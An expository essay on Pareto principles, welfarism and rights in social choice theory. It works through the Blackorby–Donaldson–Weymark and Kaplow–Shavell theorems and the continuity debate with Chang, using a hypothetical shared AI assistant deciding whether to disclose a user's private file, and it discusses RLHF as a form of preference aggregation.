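# Pareto principles, rights and fairness in the aggregation of stakeholder preferences

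## Preferences, utilities, Pareto principles and welfarism

Social choice theory is the study of how the preferences, interests or judgments of many people can combine into a single ranking or decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the eighteenth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* it took off in the twentieth with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Economists and philosophers use it to compare voting systems, policies and whole states of society. Computer scientists have recently begun to apply it to AI systems, which often have to serve people who want different things.

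The Pareto principles, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, are among the conditions that theorists most often impose on a collective ranking. In the simplest version, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place the preferred option higher. Few people object to this. However, several theorems show that if a ranking satisfies a Pareto principle and some further conditions, it can depend only on how well each person fares, so rights and fair treatment count only through their effects on people. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) state one such result in their title, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*.

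### Options, utilities and profiles

An option is anything that someone might rank or choose, such as an answer from a chatbot, a policy or a complete state of the world. A stakeholder is a person whose interests or preferences the ranking should take into account. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) details the standard set-up, which has at least three options and a fixed list of n people. Each person i has a utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a number Uᵢ(x) to every option x. An option's utility vector lists each person's utility for that option. If x has the vector (5, 3), the first person's utility under x is 5 and the second person's is 3. A profile consists of one utility function for each person, so with two people and three options it is a table of six numbers.

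An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a social ranking of the options. Theorists usually require this ranking to be an ordering, meaning that it is complete (it compares any two options) and transitive (if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z). A rule may also use information other than utilities. Blackorby and his co-authors give each option a full description of everything else that might matter, such as who promised what to whom, and allow the rule to use it.

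In some settings, as in an election, the profile contains only rankings, and even then the choice of rule can decide the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three candidates, X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. The Borda count gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second place, so Z wins with 25 points, followed by Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff first removes Z, which has the fewest first places (six), and X, which came last under Borda, then beats Y by 12 votes to 11.

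When a profile does contain numbers, they can measure either how well an option serves a person or how highly the person ranks it. Blackorby and colleagues use utility in the first sense, to measure how good a person's life is from that person's own point of view. Actual preferences can differ from this measure because people reason badly, lack information or care about others. A later paper, *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004), discusses Sen's worry that people in bad circumstances learn to want little, so a ranking based on their desires would understate their deprivation. The difference between what people want and what is good for them also matters for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences and interests as things a system might serve, and asks whether an agent should do what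 its user intends or what is good for the user.

Adding utilities makes sense only if a unit of gain for one person is comparable with a unit of gain for another. Suppose option x gives two people utilities of (3, 1) and option y gives them (1, 4). Then y has the higher total, 5 to 4. Multiplying the first person's utilities by ten does not change what that person prefers, but the utilities become (30, 1) and (10, 4), and x now has the higher total, 31 to 14. The Pareto principles do not need this comparability, because they compare each person's utility under one option only with the same person's utility under another. This is much of their appeal to anyone who doubts that different people's welfare can be measured on a common scale.

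### The Pareto principles

Weak Pareto requires the social ranking to place one option above another if everyone strictly prefers it. Strong Pareto requires this if at least one person is better off under the first option and no one is worse off. Pareto indifference requires the social ranking to rank two options equally if everyone is indifferent between them. The following pairs, for two people, show when each principle applies.

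| Utilities under x | Utilities under y | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | (5, 3) | x above y | x above y | does not apply |
| (6, 3) | (5, 3) | does not apply | x above y | does not apply |
| (5, 3) | (5, 3) | does not apply | does not apply | x and y tie |
| (6, 2) | (5, 3) | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |

The last row, where one person gains and another loses, is the usual case in politics and in the design of shared systems, and there no Pareto principle determines which option is better. A Pareto principle constrains aggregation rules but is far from being a complete rule itself.

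Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, because an option that is better for everyone is better for someone and worse for no one. The converse is false. Maximin, which ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person, satisfies weak Pareto but ranks (6, 3) and (5, 3) equally, so it violates strong Pareto.

Pareto indifference is a separate requirement from strong Pareto as defined above, although some authors, including Blackorby and colleagues, build it into their definition of strong Pareto. Suppose a rule ranks options by total utility and, when totals are equal, ranks the option that keeps more promises higher. This rule satisfies strong Pareto, because the total rises whenever someone gains and no one loses. But it can rank one option above another when each person is as well off under one as under the other, which Pareto indifference forbids. Conversely, a rule that declares every pair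 of options a tie satisfies Pareto indifference but violates weak Pareto.

### What welfarism allows and what it leaves out

Welfarism is the view that people's utilities alone determine how options rank. Sen gave the word this sense in the late 1970s. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, distinguishes single-profile from multi-profile welfarism. Single-profile welfarism requires that, for a given set of people with given utility functions (a profile), a ranking of utility vectors determines the ranking of options. Multi-profile welfarism adds that the same ranking of vectors applies in every profile. A rule that ranked options by total utility in one profile and by the worst-off person's utility in another could be welfarist within each profile, but it would not be in the multi-profile sense.

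Nebel also argues that a planner could consider only welfare and still have no ordering of the options. Some people would save a large group from a moderate impairment before one person from a severe one, and a still larger group from a slight impairment before the group with the moderate one. Yet they would save the one person before any number of people with a slight impairment. These choices form a cycle, so no ordering can produce them, even though each depends only on how people fare. A system that gives every option a numerical score and picks the higher one cannot choose this way, because numbers are ordered.

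Welfarist rules rank options using only people's utilities, but they can differ in how they treat inequality. Utilitarianism, one of many such rules, ranks options by the sum of utilities, so it places (8, 1) above (4, 4), with a total of 9 against 8. Maximin ranks (4, 4) higher because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 1. Adding the square roots of utilities also ranks (4, 4) higher, with a total of 4 against about 3.83, because this rule gives less weight to each extra unit the more a person already has. Leximin follows maximin but compares the next-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied, which avoids maximin's conflict with strong Pareto.

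*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a grid operator who must cut the power that households feed in from their own generators, because the network cannot carry all of it. If every household loses the same amount of welfare per unit cut, the utilitarian rule minimises the total cut, even if that falls heavily on a few households. Maximin instead minimises the largest cut to any one household. Maximin is also a welfarist rule, so an engineer can be a welfarist and still care about spreading burdens evenly.

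What welfarism excludes is non-welfare information, meaning any fact about an option other than people's utilities. Blackorby and colleagues divide such facts into social ones, for instance whether there is a free press, and individual ones, for instance whether a person tends to work hard. Nebel's examples are which of a person's rights an option respects, and how deserving or responsible the person is. For a system that handles requests from several users the list would include:

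- whether a user consented to a use of personal data
- whether the system kept something confidential that a user had told it in confidence
- whether someone deserves a benefit, by having done the work for it
- whether the system gave equal treatment to two users with the same claim

A welfarist can still take these facts into account through their effects on well-being. A breach of confidence, for example, usually hurts someone and so lowers that person's utility. Blackorby and colleagues want a broad account of well-being that includes autonomy, liberty and good relationships, so that a welfarist ranking can give such things weight. In their 2004 paper, they use the example of selling kidneys for transplant. A welfarist can oppose a market in kidneys because sellers may misjudge their own long-term interests, because it may widen inequalities in well-being, or because criminals may start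 to supply it. But a welfarist cannot hold that the market makes things worse if each person is exactly as well off with it as without it.

Many moral views give rights a stronger role. Gabriel describes rights as claims of individuals against collectives. These claims resist aggregation and mark out things that no one may do to a person. On that view, a violation counts against an option even when the person suffers no net loss. Gabriel adds that it may be hard to guarantee respect for rights in systems that learn and decide mainly by maximising a reward.

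### How a reward model pools many people's judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, contains an aggregation rule even if its designers don't think of it that way. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores outputs, to match these choices as closely as possible, and train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this method assumes a single true reward function, which everyone's comparisons reflect apart from noise. If seventy annotators prefer a blunt answer and thirty prefer a gentle one, each for good reasons, the method treats the split as random error around one shared standard and gives the blunt answer the higher score. It therefore combines many people's comparisons into one ranking of outputs, and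 Conitzer and colleagues call it "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Developers have recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but the stakeholders, the people whom the system affects, may be a much larger and different group.

### Two users and a private file

Two users share an assistant that holds a private file belonging to user 1. Under option A, the assistant keeps the file private. Under option B, it discloses the file but compensates user 1. Option B+ is option B plus one cent for each user, which adds 0.01 to each user's utility.

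| Option | User 1's file | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | private | (5, 5) |
| B | disclosed, with compensation to user 1 | (5, 5) |
| B+ | disclosed, with compensation to user 1 and a cent for each user | (5.01, 5.01) |

The numbers measure how well each option serves each user, all things considered, including any distress, embarrassment or loss of control that the disclosure causes user 1. The compensation exactly offsets these harms, so A and B differ in what happens to the file and who is paid what, but not in how well off anyone is.

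Weak Pareto ranks B+ above both A and B, because each user is a cent better off in B+. Neither weak nor strong Pareto ranks A against B. A designer who thinks that confidentiality matters in its own right will want to rank A above B, while a welfarist will rank them equally, as Pareto indifference requires. If the system ranks A above B and respects weak Pareto, it must rank B+ first, A second and B third. An extra cent for each user is then enough to move the disclosure from below A to above it.

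## Pareto indifference and the exclusion of non-welfare information

Pareto indifference requires a ranking to treat two options as tied if each person's utility is the same in both, as with A and B in the example of the shared assistant. In 1990, Blackorby, Donaldson and the economist John Weymark proved that if a transitive ranking meets this requirement, rights and fairness can affect how it compares any two options, including those with different utilities, only through people's utilities.

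### The single-profile theorem

Weymark (2017), in *Conundrums for nonconsequentialists*, gives a version of the theorem for one fixed profile and at least three options. The social ranking must be transitive and reflexive, which means that every option ranks at least as high as itself. It need not be complete, so it may leave some pairs of options unranked. Write U(x) for the utility vector of option x. Single-profile welfarism holds if there is a ranking of utility vectors, R\*, such that for all options x and y:

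x ranks at least as high as y if and only if U(x) ranks at least as high as U(y) under R\*.

The theorem is that a reflexive and transitive social ranking satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if it satisfies single-profile welfarism with a reflexive and transitive R\*. If the social ranking is complete, R\* is also complete over all the vectors that occur in the profile.

For one direction of the proof, suppose welfarism holds and x and y have the same vector u. Since R\* is reflexive, u ranks at least as high as itself. So x and y each rank at least as high as the other, which means they tie.

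For the other direction, suppose Pareto indifference holds and x ranks at least as high as y. Let w be any option with the same utility vector as x, and z any option with the same utility vector as y. Pareto indifference implies that w ties with x and y ties with z. Since x ranks at least as high as y, w ranks at least as high as z by transitivity. The ranking of x and y therefore carries over to every other pair of options with the same two vectors, however much they differ in other ways.

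R\* can now be defined as the relation that ranks vectors u and v in the same way as the social ranking ranks any option with vector u and any option with vector v. It makes no difference which options one picks, because the previous step showed that all such pairs rank alike. R\* is reflexive because one can pick the same option twice when u and v are equal. It is transitive because any three vectors belong to three options, and the social ranking of those options is transitive.

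Two more options for the shared assistant show how a rule about ties affects other comparisons. Under C the assistant keeps user 1's file private but does user 2's work first, and under D it discloses the file. Both give utilities of (4, 7). If the system ranks A above D, it must also rank B above C, because A ties with B and C ties with D. The option that keeps the file private wins the first comparison and the option that discloses it wins the second, so both rankings depend only on the system placing (5, 5) above (4, 7). A designer who saw only that A beat D might wrongly conclude that confidentiality helped A to win.

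Some non-welfare facts can still matter within a single profile. Weymark points out that weighted utilitarianism could base each person's weight on their parents' heights, because those heights are the same under every option. By the same reasoning, an assistant could give double weight to the user who pays for it and remain welfarist in the single-profile sense. The theorem excludes facts that vary between options while people's utilities stay the same, such as whether the assistant kept a confidence. To exclude the fixed facts as well, one has to compare different profiles, which requires an independence condition.

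The designer who ranks A above B because A keeps the file private therefore violates Pareto indifference. No ranking of utility vectors could reproduce the designer's ranking, since it would have to place (5, 5) above itself. Declaring A and B incomparable also violates Pareto indifference, which requires that they be tied.

### Rankings that are not transitive

Weymark gives a three-option example to show that the theorem needs transitivity. Two people each have the same utility under x as under y, while under z the first is better off and the second worse off. Suppose the utility vectors are (5, 5) for both x and y, and (6, 3) for z. The social ranking ties x and y but puts x above z and z above y. Pareto indifference holds, because x and y are the only options with the same utility vector and they are tied. But no ranking of utility vectors can produce this social ranking, because it would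 have to put (5, 5) above (6, 3) to rank x above z, and (6, 3) above (5, 5) to rank z above y.

A designer could naturally arrive at such a ranking. Suppose x keeps the file private and y discloses it. The designer accepts that x and y are equally good when everyone is equally well off under both, but considers confidentiality whenever users' interests conflict. This is enough to rank x above z and y below z.

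Economists have proposed something similar for taxes. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, examines a method that Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva published in 2016. Each taxpayer gets a weight, which may reflect fairness or desert as well as need, and a small reform is an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. A libertarian version gives more weight to people who have already paid more tax. The method does not rely on an overall ranking of tax policies, and any policy that is optimal by its standard is also Pareto efficient among nearby policies that raise the same revenue. It therefore seems to combine the Pareto principle with wider values, but Sher proves that its comparisons form cycles unless the weights have an essentially utilitarian structure. In a cycle, one tax policy is better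 than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. Cycles can arise even among policies that differ very little and raise the same revenue.

Giving up transitivity therefore avoids the theorem, but it has serious drawbacks for anyone who has to choose, and it is not an option for a system that scores its outputs.

### The case for Pareto indifference

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, write that welfarism "rests mainly" on Pareto indifference. They defend this principle with a condition from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, call minimal individual goodness. Under this condition, one option can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Without it, they argue, we risk recommending "empty gestures" that benefit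 no one and may harm some people or everyone.

Pareto indifference follows from Goodin's condition if the ranking is complete. When everyone is equally well off under A and B, neither option is better for anyone, so neither is better overall. A complete ranking must therefore rank them as equally good. Without completeness the argument fails, because someone could accept Goodin's condition and still hold that A and B are incomparable.

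Blackorby and colleagues also prove that, for complete rankings, Goodin's condition is equivalent to Pareto indifference combined with a principle they call Pareto weak preference, which says that an option that is better for someone and worse for no one ranks at least as high. The two halves of the argument about empty gestures support different principles. The danger of harming people supports Pareto weak preference, since a ranking that violates it can favour an option under which some people lose and nobody gains. But ranking A above B harms neither user, so the argument's only objection to that ranking is that the gesture is empty. Someone who thinks that keeping a confidence matters in its own right would disagree, so here the argument for Goodin's condition comes close to assuming its conclusion.

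In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990) tries to argue for welfarism from premises that a critic might accept. He begins with a world that contains no conscious beings, now or ever, and claims that nothing in it matters morally. He then extends the claim to a world whose inhabitants can perceive things but cannot feel pleasure or pain. To answer those who think that lying would still be wrong there, Ng imagines another world where lying is harmless and people enjoy it as we enjoy jokes. He removes all feeling from our world and the joking world, along with all memory of what came before, and makes any small changes needed for the two to be identical. People from our world would call lying in the resulting world wrong and people from the joking world would call it good, though they would be judging the same world. Ng concludes that nothing matters where nobody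 can feel, and infers that what matters in our own world is ultimately its effect on feelings.

The argument is weak at its last step, where Ng says that there is no morally relevant difference between something that affects no feelings in a world without feeling and something that affects no feelings in a world like ours. A defender of rights can reply that perhaps only beings who can suffer have rights, so a broken confidence means nothing in the first world but wrongs someone in the second, even when it does no harm.

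The appeal of Pareto indifference also depends on what the utilities measure. If they represent preferences and user 1 cares about confidentiality for its own sake, A and B have equal utilities only if the compensation makes up for that concern too. User 1's indifference is then a good reason to treat the options as equal, although nobody has asked user 1 for permission. If the utilities measure well-being, both users might prefer A on principle but fare equally well under A and B, and Pareto indifference would still require a tie.

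Ng favours the second reading, partly because people care about others, as when a soldier volunteers for a mission that means certain death. If a person's preferences already give weight to everyone else's welfare, adding up preferences counts that welfare twice. This is a reasonable argument for leaving altruism out of the sum, but a weaker one for having a ranking ignore a preference that both users hold about how the assistant treats them.

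### Torture, sadism and the colour of bedroom walls

Sen published two attacks on welfarism in 1979, *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* and *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*. In the latter he set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism, the view that the goodness of consequences settles what is right. His best-known case compares two policies affecting a badly off person and a well-off person. One gives some of the well-off person's goods to the badly off one. The other leaves the goods where they are and lets the badly off person torture the well-off one, and each person ends up with the same utility as under redistribution.

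Suppose the utilities are (3, 10) if nothing changes and (6, 9) under either redistribution or torture. Redistribution raises the total from 13 to 15 and the lowest utility from 3 to 6, so utilitarianism and maximin both rank it above doing nothing. By Pareto indifference, torture ties with redistribution, so by transitivity torture also ranks above doing nothing. Any welfarist rule that ranks torture below doing nothing must also rank redistribution below doing nothing.

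Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, defended the view against Sen by treating the ban on torture as a secondary rule justified by long-run welfare. A society that permitted torture whenever a welfare calculation favoured it would make mistakes and spread fear and cruelty. This explains why a welfarist would want a firm ban in practice. It may also explain why the case repels us, since our reactions come from a world in which torture never has such tidy effects. But the numbers in this case include all effects by stipulation, even long-run ones. A welfarist who accepts the stipulation has to say that the two policies are equally good, and that our reluctance to say so is a poor guide in such an artificial case. The two sides disagree largely over whether this answer is acceptable.

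Another objection concerns motives. Weymark notes that Pareto indifference gives no role to a person's reasons for assigning a utility to an option, so a sadist's pleasure in torture counts like any other pleasure. To separate the motive from the harm, suppose that the same accident injures the same stranger under two options. A man watches the accident and enjoys it under one option, while under the other he is at a concert that he enjoys just as much. Everyone is equally well off either way, so Pareto indifference requires the two options to be ranked equally.

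Ng (1990) answers objections of this kind by judging motives and consequences separately. His example is a person who tries, at great personal sacrifice, to save a dying stranger but hastens the death through ignorance, and another who tries to kill for fun but happens to do some good. We can praise the first motive and condemn the second, and confine welfarism to the consequences. A welfarist can likewise think badly of the man who enjoys the accident without ranking that option lower. This works well for judging people but is less useful for choosing between the options, because the separate judgment about motives either changes the ranking, which breaks Pareto indifference, or makes no difference to the choice. A welfarist could instead deny that malicious pleasure makes anyone's life go better. The utilities would then differ and the principle would no longer apply, although a slightly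 better concert ticket, or some other benefit, could make them equal again.

Weymark's other example is the right to choose the colour of one's own bedroom walls, whatever the effects on utility. The difficulty arises when people care about the colour of other people's walls. Suppose a landlord will repaint one room, either Ann's bedroom or the hall she shares with Bob, in white or blue. Ann prefers white and Bob prefers blue, and they care equally about both rooms.

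| Room painted | Utilities if white (Ann, Bob) | Utilities if blue (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's bedroom | (6, 3) | (5, 5) |
| Shared hall | (6, 3) | (5, 5) |

Most people would let Ann decide about her bedroom but not about the hall, where the landlord might reasonably go by the total and choose blue. Pareto indifference forbids that combination. The white bedroom ties with the white hall, and the blue bedroom ties with the blue hall, so if white ranks higher in the bedroom it must rank higher in the hall too. Ann either has a special say over both rooms or over neither. (Sen's liberal paradox is a related conflict, between individual rights and weak Pareto.)

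Welfarists can reply that the table leaves out part of Ann's well-being, because the broad account that Blackorby and colleagues favour also counts liberty. If getting her way in her own room adds 2 to Ann's well-being, the white bedroom gives (8, 3), a total of 11 against 10 for blue. The hall's figures do not change, so the landlord can treat the two rooms differently. This reply may be enough for many everyday liberties.

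The right that Weymark describes holds whatever the utilities are, but this one still depends on them. If one more neighbour shares Bob's tastes, the totals for the bedroom become 14 for white and 15 for blue, and Ann loses her choice of white. Someone who thinks that the neighbours' tastes should have no bearing on Ann's bedroom will not accept a right that depends on how many neighbours share Bob's tastes.

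### The cost of giving up Pareto indifference

These objections carry more force against Pareto indifference than they would against weak Pareto, because violating the two principles affects users very differently. A system that ranks A above B+ violates weak Pareto, and if it acts on that ranking, both users miss out on a cent and can complain. If it ranks A above B, it violates Pareto indifference, but acting on that ranking keeps the file private and leaves neither user worse off than under B.

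A rule can also violate Pareto indifference while satisfying the other Pareto principles and transitivity. One example is a rule that ranks options by total utility and breaks ties in favor of confidentiality. But confidentiality then matters only when totals are exactly equal, and people who value rights usually want them to have more influence than that.

Sher goes further and thinks that a tax policy might be an improvement even if it leaves everyone slightly worse off, provided that it is much fairer. He also sketches an approach that trades off libertarian rights against the satisfaction of preferences. He notes that Sen takes the conflict between the Pareto principle and non-welfare values as a reason not to insist on the principle, whereas Kaplow and Shavell take it as a reason to exclude those values.

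A more cautious defender of rights would prefer to drop Pareto indifference but keep weak Pareto, so that no choice makes everyone worse off. Whether this is possible depends on continuity. Weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference if everyone benefits from more of some divisible good, such as money, and a small enough change in that good can never overturn a strict ranking.

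## The Kaplow–Shavell theorem and the case for continuity

The main obstacle to dropping Pareto indifference while keeping weak Pareto is a theorem that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published in 2001. They asked whether officials who choose legal rules should give fairness any weight beyond its effects on people's well-being. They proved that if a ranking gives fairness such weight, and also responds smoothly to some good that everyone wants, it will sometimes favour an option that is worse for everyone.

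### Statement and proof

An option here is a complete state of the world, including how much of each good every person has. A social welfare function F gives each option x a number F(x), with higher numbers for better options, so the ranking it produces is complete and transitive. Kaplow and Shavell assume that there is some good, such as money, with two properties:

- If everyone gets more of the good and nothing else changes, everyone's utility rises.
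- F is continuous in the good, so a small enough change in people's amounts of it changes F by as little as one likes.

The theorem is that any such F that satisfies weak Pareto depends only on people's utilities. The shared assistant example is enough to show the proof.

1. Suppose F uses non-welfare information. Then F must differ between some two options that give each person the same utility, since otherwise one could work out F from the utilities alone. Let these be A, which keeps the file private, and B, which discloses it, with F(A) > F(B).
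2. Let B(ε) be B with an extra amount ε of money for each user. As ε shrinks, F(B(ε)) approaches F(B) by continuity. So for some small enough ε, F(A) > F(B(ε)).
3. Each user is better off under B(ε) than under B, and equally well off under A and B. So each user is better off under B(ε) than under A.
4. Weak Pareto therefore requires F(B(ε)) > F(A), which contradicts step 2.

B+ from the original example is B(ε) with ε equal to one cent, which may be too much for step 2. If the designer thinks that confidentiality is worth only a tenth of a cent, B+ will rank above A, but the proof still works with a gain of a hundredth of a cent each.

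*Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) explains the proof with a legal example. Under a regime called Fair, wrongdoers compensate their victims. Under Unfair, wrongdoers pay higher fines instead and social insurance covers the victims, so everyone is exactly as well off as under Fair. Unfair-II is Unfair with slightly lower running costs, which saves each person perhaps a penny. If it matters in its own right that wrongdoers compensate their victims, Fair ranks above Unfair. If the saving is small enough, Fair also ranks above Unfair-II, even though everyone is better off under Unfair-II.

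Continuity is used only in step 2, to derive Pareto indifference from weak Pareto. The proof shows that if options A and B have the same utilities, neither can rank above the other, so a complete ranking must tie them. If the ranking is incomplete, the proof does not rule out that A and B are incomparable. The step from Pareto indifference to welfarism uses the single-profile theorem of Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, which relies on transitivity.

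Step 2 also needs much less than full continuity. Whenever A ranks above B, there only has to be some gain for everyone that is too small to lift B above A. This weaker condition allows jumps elsewhere in the ranking, but it requires slightly improved versions of B to exist, and a short menu may not contain any.

### An ordering that escapes the theorem

The theorem is false without continuity. One counterexample is the rule that ranks options by total utility and uses confidentiality to break ties. Let T(x) be the total utility of option x, and let r(x) be 1 if the file stays private under x and 0 if the assistant discloses it. Then x ranks at least as high as y if T(x) > T(y), or if T(x) = T(y) and r(x) ≥ r(y).

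This ranking is complete, because any two totals can be compared, and so can any two values of r. To see that it is transitive, suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. Then T(x) ≥ T(y) ≥ T(z). If either inequality is strict, x has a higher total than z and ranks above it. If neither is strict, all three totals are equal and r(x) ≥ r(y) ≥ r(z), so x ranks at least as high as z.

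Weak Pareto holds because the total rises when everyone gains. The ranking uses non-welfare information, since it places A above B although both have utilities of (5, 5). It is discontinuous because B(ε) has a higher total than A for every positive ε.

The law professor Howard Chang uses a tie-breaker of this kind in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) to show that the theorem requires continuity. He therefore argues, correctly as a point of logic, that Kaplow and Shavell overstate their result when they say in their title that "any" non-welfarist method violates the Pareto principle.

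No numerical score can represent the tie-breaking ordering if totals can take every value in some interval. Suppose one could. For each total, take one option that keeps the file private and one that discloses it. The private option must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different totals cannot overlap, because an option with a higher total must always score higher. Each gap therefore contains a different rational number, so there must be at least as many rational numbers as totals. This is impossible, because the rational numbers are countable and the totals in an interval are not. Kaplow and Shavell's framework assigns each option a number, so it excludes the tie-breaker on such a set of options even before they assume continuity.

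### Chang's case against continuity

The theorem circulated as a working paper from 1999, and the *Yale Law Journal* published an exchange about it in 2000. It proves that weak Pareto, continuity and independent weight for fairness cannot all hold. Kaplow and Shavell give up fairness. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, accepts the proof but sees no reason why a ranking has to be continuous. Chang thinks that continuity is the least important of the three, and that someone who believes in the other two can treat the proof as a reason to reject continuity.

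He points out that any theory with lexical priority has jumps, including some purely welfarist ones. Leximin, for example, ranks (3, 9) above (3, 7), because the worst-off are tied and the other person has more. But if each person in the second option gains 0.01, leximin ranks the result, (3.01, 7.01), above (3, 9), and it would do so however small the gain was. If leximin is a serious theory, a jump of this kind is not enough to dismiss a theory of fairness.

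The comparison with leximin helps Chang less than it seems to. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, quote the economist Marc Fleurbaey's remark that leximin is the only sensible ranking that continuity excludes, and that even leximin is the limit of a family of continuous rankings. One such family, for positive utilities, adds up 1/uᵏ for each person's utility u and ranks options with a smaller sum higher. With k = 1, (3, 9) ranks above (3.01, 7.01). With k = 5 the order is reversed, matching leximin, and larger values of k bring the ranking closer to leximin. Every ranking in the family satisfies strong Pareto.

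Adding a small bonus δ to the total of any option that keeps the file private approximates the tie-breaker in a similar way. The resulting rankings are continuous in money and approach the tie-breaker as δ shrinks. But each violates weak Pareto, because B does not rank above A when both users gain but their gains total less than δ. So someone who likes leximin but worries about jumps can use a continuous ranking that is nearly the same and still satisfies Pareto, while the theorem rules this out for someone who likes the tie-breaker.

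Chang also notes that social choice theorists rarely impose continuity. Kaplow and Shavell reply that much of the literature deals only with discrete options and uses only rankings, so the question of small changes does not arise there. This is a fair explanation of the practice, though it doesn't show that continuity is a reasonable requirement.

### The weight that a tie-breaker gives to rights

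Kaplow and Shavell argue for continuity on the ground that a ranking without it gives fairness only infinitesimal weight. Someone who rejects continuity to keep weak Pareto must accept that any amount of unfairness matters less than the smallest saving per person, even a billionth of a cent. Chang had suggested that a slight gain might have a discontinuous effect if everyone in society shares it. Kaplow and Shavell reply that the number of people makes no difference, because the gain can be as small as one likes. For example, each person in a population of a million could get a millionth of a peanut.

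Even an extremely lopsided trade-off satisfies continuity, so the proof still applies to a ranking in which a very small gain outweighs a very large unfairness, with the exchange rate capped at a trillion to one. Suppose the bonus δ for keeping the file private is a trillionth of a unit of utility. If B gives each user an extra tenth of a trillionth, B's total rises by only a fifth of a trillionth, so A still ranks higher although both users would be better off under B.

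This example also shows that a violation of weak Pareto can be small. If the bonus is δ, the value the designer places on confidentiality, the system never passes over a gain for both users that totals more than δ. So a designer who regards weak Pareto as inviolable may worry more about the theorem than one who values confidentiality at a dollar and accepts that users should sometimes forgo that much for it.

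Kaplow and Shavell add that the jump must occur wherever fairness affects the ranking, because the proof applies to any pair of options with equal utilities and different ranks. Suppose a system uses confidentiality only to break ties when the file is a shopping list, but gives it a weight of one dollar when the file is a medical record. The system then violates weak Pareto, but only for medical records. To satisfy it there too, the system would have to let a fraction of a cent outweigh the privacy of a medical record.

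They say that they would not take seriously a notion of fairness that only broke exact ties, and this objection to the tie-breaker is hard to dispute. Under this ordering, a tiny gain to both users is enough to justify disclosing the file, and disclosure can be ranked higher even when user 1 loses. For example, an option that discloses the file with utilities of (4, 7) has a total of 11, so it ranks above A because user 2's gain outweighs user 1's loss.

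Chang has in mind a different kind of rule, in which everyone has a right to the fair option but can waive it. If everyone would gain by waiving it, however little, they can do so, and this produces the jump. If anyone would lose, fairness takes priority over welfare. Such a rule would protect user 1 against the option with (4, 7), so it does not make fairness trivial the way the tie-breaker does. However, its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available, so it violates independence.

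Kaplow and Shavell also sketch an argument that does not begin with options of equal utility. Suppose the system ranks A, with (5, 5), above an option that discloses the file and gives (3, 8), although disclosure has the higher total, 11 instead of 10. Now keep the disclosure but redistribute money to split the same total evenly, giving (5.5, 5.5). The disclosure is as unfair as before and total welfare is no higher, so it seems that the system should still prefer A. But both users would now be better off with the disclosure than with A.

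They acknowledge that a rigorous version of this argument needs stronger assumptions, including that redistribution does not affect how much the disclosure matters. A designer might reply that the disclosure was objectionable partly because it made user 1 worse off, and that user 1 no longer has this complaint at (5.5, 5.5). This reply is close to Chang's idea that rights should protect people whose interests are at stake. The tie-breaker avoids the argument at an earlier step because it never ranks A above an option with a higher total.

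### Absolute rights

Treating a right as absolute seems to conflict with continuity, because no finite amount of money can make up for violating the right. But as Kaplow and Shavell point out, this discontinuity runs in the opposite direction from the one that would avoid the theorem. To satisfy weak Pareto, the ranking must let any gain in money override the right.

Suppose a system ranks every option that keeps the file private above every option that discloses any of it, and uses total utility only to compare options within each group. Small changes in money never overturn a strict ranking, because they cannot change whether an option keeps the file private, and within each group total utility varies smoothly with money. The rule is therefore continuous in money, so the theorem applies. It ranks A above B even if B gives each user an extra 100 units of utility, which is a much larger violation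 of weak Pareto than a bonus of a trillionth would produce.

The rule is discontinuous in the share of the file that the assistant discloses. It ranks keeping the whole file private above disclosing any part of it, however small, whatever the users get in return. When the share disclosed reaches zero, the ranking depends on money again. This discontinuity does not exempt the rule from the theorem, because the proof only requires continuity in one good that everyone wants.

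The table compares A with three versions of B under four rules. In the last version, B gives each user 100 extra units of utility.

| Rule | A or B | A or B+ | A or B with 100 extra each | Continuous in money | Weak Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | tie | B+ | B | yes | yes |
| Total utility, with confidentiality breaking ties | A | B+ | B | no | yes |
| Total utility, plus 1 if the file is private | A | A | B | yes | no |
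| Confidentiality first, then total utility | A | A | A | yes | no |

Most people who care about confidentiality probably hold something like the third view, which gives it substantial but limited weight. The theorem shows that they cannot also accept weak Pareto without exception.

### When everyone is in the same position

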